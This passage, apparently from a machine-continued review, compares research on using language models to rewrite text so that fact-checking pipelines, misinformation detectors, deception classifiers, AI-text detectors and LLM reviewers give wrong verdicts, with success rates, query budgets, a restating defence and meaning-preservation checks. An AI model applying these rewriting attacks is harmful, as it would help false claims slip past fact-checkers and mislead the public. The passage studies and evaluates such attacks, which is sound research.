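4. If the label is wrong and the rewrite passes every check, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise a second GPT-4o agent revises the instructions, using the earlier attempts and their results, and the attack returns to step 1.

The attack gives up after ten queries. It costs about $0.30 to $0.50 per claim.

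Bethany and colleagues tested it on 500 political statements that the website PolitiFact had fact-checked. Three of the pipelines are modern systems that search the web and use a language model to judge the evidence. The fourth, ClaimBuster, is older and looks for evidence by matching words. In the table, "fixed instructions" means the second agent never revises the instructions. Every column after the second gives success rates.

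| Pipeline | Clean accuracy | Best word-level attack | Fixed instructions | Revised instructions | Revised instructions, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar (from the company Perplexity) | 86.2% | 1.16% | 14.55% | 19.95% | 10.43% |
| ICL | 71.2% | 3.90% | 20.11% | 30.35% | 10.57% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 2.18% | 35.92% | 40.34% | 20.77% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 26.56% | 95.02% | 97.02% | 58.28% |

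The rates appear to be shares of the claims that each pipeline labelled correctly before the attack. If so, the attack lowers accuracy to about 69% for Sonar, 50% for ICL, 49% for Verifact and 2% for ClaimBuster.

ClaimBuster's result is less dramatic than it looks because Bethany and colleagues count a verdict of insufficient information as an error, and ClaimBuster often returns that verdict when a claim is reworded. That might satisfy someone spreading a false claim, but it isn't the same as having the claim labelled true.

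The modern pipelines were also weaker than their accuracy suggests. About 85% of the claims in the dataset are false, so a program that always answered "false" would be right 85% of the time. Only Sonar did better. A more accurate fact-checker might be harder to fool.

The comparison puts the word-level attacks at a disadvantage. TextFooler and the three others need scores, which the pipelines don't give, so they attacked a RoBERTa substitute and relied on transfer to the pipelines. They also had a limit of ten queries. If that limit included queries to the substitute, TextFooler could not have ranked all the words in an average claim, because it needs one query per word and the average claim has roughly 17 words.

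Bethany and colleagues acknowledge the inequality, but argue that the results with fixed instructions show that most of the advantage comes from rewriting. However, the version with fixed instructions also benefited from querying the pipelines directly. A fairer comparison would use a label-only word-swap attack such as LimeAttack, which could query the pipelines too. It would probably do badly with ten queries, but the experiment doesn't show how badly.

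The defence uses GPT-4o to restate each claim in simple, direct language before the pipeline checks it. This reduced the attack success rate by 40% to 65%. The defence seems to have been tested only on rewrites made against undefended pipelines, so an attacker who could query a defended one might do better. Bethany and colleagues also don't report how the defence affects accuracy on ordinary claims. Simplifying a claim could change its meaning, just as the attack's rewriting could.

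### How much feedback a rewriter needs

Revising the instructions raised the success rate by 4.4 to 10.2 percentage points on the modern pipelines. This understates the total value of feedback, because the version with fixed instructions also had up to ten attempts and used the pipeline's verdicts to know when to stop. But the second agent saw the results of the meaning checks as well as the verdicts, so some of the gain may come from producing more rewrites that pass those checks rather than from feedback about the target.

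Sultana and colleagues made a similar comparison with two of their own label-only attacks, each with up to eight rounds of feedback. In the simpler one, a language model gets feedback on whether its last rewrite fooled the target and whether it was similar enough to the original, then tries again. In the other, one model suggests why the target gave its answer, and another turns that explanation into new instructions for the rewriter. Against GPT-4o, the extra models raised the success rate on one set of spam messages from 25.3% to 51.5%. On the other four sets they added less than five points, and they raised the cost from $0.015 to $0.07 per text.

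In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish true personal stories from invented ones, then had Llama 3.3 rewrite stories to reverse the classifier's label. Llama had up to ten attempts and received the predicted label and the classifier's confidence after each. As a control, it also paraphrased the stories once without being told about the classifier, which makes it possible to separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of trying to fool the target.

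| | Invented story labelled true | True story labelled invented |
|---|---|---|
| One plain paraphrase | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| First attempt to fool the classifier | 53.8% | 0.0% |
| Up to ten attempts, with feedback | 90.6% | 4.2% |

For invented stories, more than a third of the labels changed after a paraphrase that wasn't meant to fool the classifier. Telling the model to fool the classifier added 18 points, and further attempts with feedback added another 37. The experiment doesn't show how much of that last gain came from the confidence scores rather than the extra attempts.

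Even detailed feedback hardly helped Llama 3.3 with true stories. People with the same feedback succeeded on 52.2% of them, so the task was possible. Llama 3.3 evidently couldn't write the kind of text that the classifier labels as invented, and scores can only help an attacker choose among the texts it can write.

Bethany and colleagues report success rates that combine attempts to make false claims look true with attempts to make true claims look false. These two directions differ so much that the combined rates may not apply equally to both.

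Tailoring a rewrite to the kind of judge it is meant to fool can also matter. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite invented stories to seem true, either to people or to a classifier. Rewrites tailored to the classifier reduced machine accuracy to 51%, about the level of guessing, compared with 63% to 78% for rewrites not tailored to it.

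### Whole rewrites or small changes

An attacker who can see the target model's scores can keep parts of a rewrite instead of accepting or rejecting all of it. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) introduced TREPAT, which splits rewrites into smaller changes. Unlike XARELLO, a reinforcement-learning attack by the same researchers, TREPAT doesn't need training on the target first.

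TREPAT splits a text into fragments and has a language model rephrase each one. In one example, the model turns "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" into "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". TREPAT compares the two and finds three changes: "rise of" to "surge in", "is resulting in" to "has caused", and "discontent" to "unease". It applies the changes in different combinations, keeping the five versions that most reduce the target's score for the original class. If it runs out of changes, it has the language model rephrase the best version so far.

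The table shows results against BERT with at most 50 queries per text. Each cell gives the success rate and the average similarity to the original, measured by BLEURT, a model trained to imitate human similarity ratings. The "whole rewrites" column is for a simpler version of TREPAT that doesn't break rephrasings into changes.

| Task and average length | BERT-Attack | TREPAT, whole rewrites | TREPAT, small changes |
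|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda, 24 words | 34.6%, 0.72 | 56.3%, 0.54 | 38.7%, 0.71 |
| Fact-checking, 41 words | 30.9%, 0.76 | 64.4%, 0.73 | 44.4%, 0.82 |
| Rumours, 320 words | 5.3%, 0.53 | 17.1%, 0.69 | 14.2%, 0.87 |
| Partisan news, 709 words | 0%, – | 30.0%, 0.90 | 18.5%, 0.94 |

On every task, whole rewrites succeeded more often than small changes but were less similar to the originals. A language model therefore doesn't remove the trade-off between success and faithfulness, but it can make it less severe. With small changes, TREPAT succeeded more often than BERT-Attack on all four tasks. Its texts were about as similar to the originals as BERT-Attack's on propaganda, and more similar on fact-checking and rumours.

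Part of TREPAT's advantage on long texts comes from the query limit. BERT-Attack uses all 50 queries to rank the words of a 709-word article, so it changes none of them. A version of BERT-Attack that skipped the ranking succeeded on 11.0% of the articles. With 250 queries per text, BeamAttack, another word-level attack, overtook TREPAT on a combined measure of success and similarity.

TREPAT also assumes less realistic access than the method of Bethany and colleagues because it requires scores. Przybyła and colleagues note that a user normally sees only whether a platform accepted or rejected a post. They chose to require scores partly so that platforms could use the tool for testing but attackers could not.

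### Whether the meaning survives

Przybyła and colleagues had two linguists compare TREPAT's texts with those of the best word-level attack in 350 cases, without knowing which was which. Where they had a preference, they judged TREPAT better at keeping the meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, but more natural in only 40% to 59%, depending on the task. TREPAT's texts sometimes repeated words, as in "their sincerely-held belief beliefs", probably because the attack joins pieces of different rephrasings.

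These preferences show that TREPAT changed the meaning less than word swaps did. They don't show how often it preserved the meaning, since the preferred text in a pair can still differ in meaning from the original.

Other human checks used looser standards. Pfründer and colleagues had 349 people rate whether stories followed realistically from a summary of the original about three sentences long. Llama 3.3's rewrites averaged 3.66 out of 5 and the originals 3.56, so the rewrites did no worse on this test. But such a short summary leaves out most of the details that a rewrite could change. In one published example, the writer picks up a niece at about nine in the morning, and Llama 3.3's version leaves out the time. *Beyond Global Scalars* is similar in this respect.

 

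*Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) tests attacks on detectors of AI-written text. Three people checked 300 pairs of texts, and the paper reports that at least 92% of the rewrites were fluent and "topically faithful", though a rewrite can stay on topic and still make a different claim. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) paraphrases scientific papers to get higher marks from language models that review them, using the marks of earlier paraphrases as a guide. It reports that human evaluators confirmed the paraphrases read naturally and kept their meaning, which is a stricter standard than staying on topic.

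Nobody has made such a check on the successful rewrites by Bethany and colleagues. Their attack relies on two similarity measures with minimum values of 0.61 and 0.77, a yes-or-no judgement from GPT-4o on whether the central claim is unchanged, and a coherence check by GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o also wrote the rewrites, so it may overlook its own mistakes. Three people judged 200 pairs of claims to help set the two minimums, but the attack did not produce these pairs. They agreed completely on coherence (a Fleiss' kappa of 1.0) and much less on meaning (a kappa of 0.61).

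Rewriting a sentence could change whether its claim is true. Suppose crime rose in most states last year but fell in a few, and a pipeline correctly labels the claim "Crime rose in every state last year" false. The rewrite "Crime rose across the country last year" is fluent and very similar, but it drops "in every state" and is arguably true. If the pipeline now labels the claim true, the attack counts as a success even though the pipeline was right both times. GPT-4o might catch this change, but the attack can try up to ten rewrites and stops at the first one that passes the checks and changes the verdict.

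Sultana and colleagues found this kind of damage when they read their own results. Some rewrites of spam kept only fragments of the original message, yet Llama-3-70B rated them as highly similar to it. Rewrites of hate speech and toxic comments were often less aggressive, and some rewrites of false political statements added fictional scenarios. The 96.8% success rate on hate speech against GPT-4o therefore probably includes messages that had lost their original purpose.

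Readers can often spot a bad word swap, such as "senorita" in a football headline, but a fluent rewrite contains no such clue. Measures of fluency don't help detect these rewrites either. The successful rewrites by Bethany and colleagues had a lower average perplexity (73 to 111, depending on the pipeline) than the original claims (207). Sultana and colleagues tested a perplexity filter set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary texts, and it missed at least 94% of the rewrites that had fooled GPT-4o.
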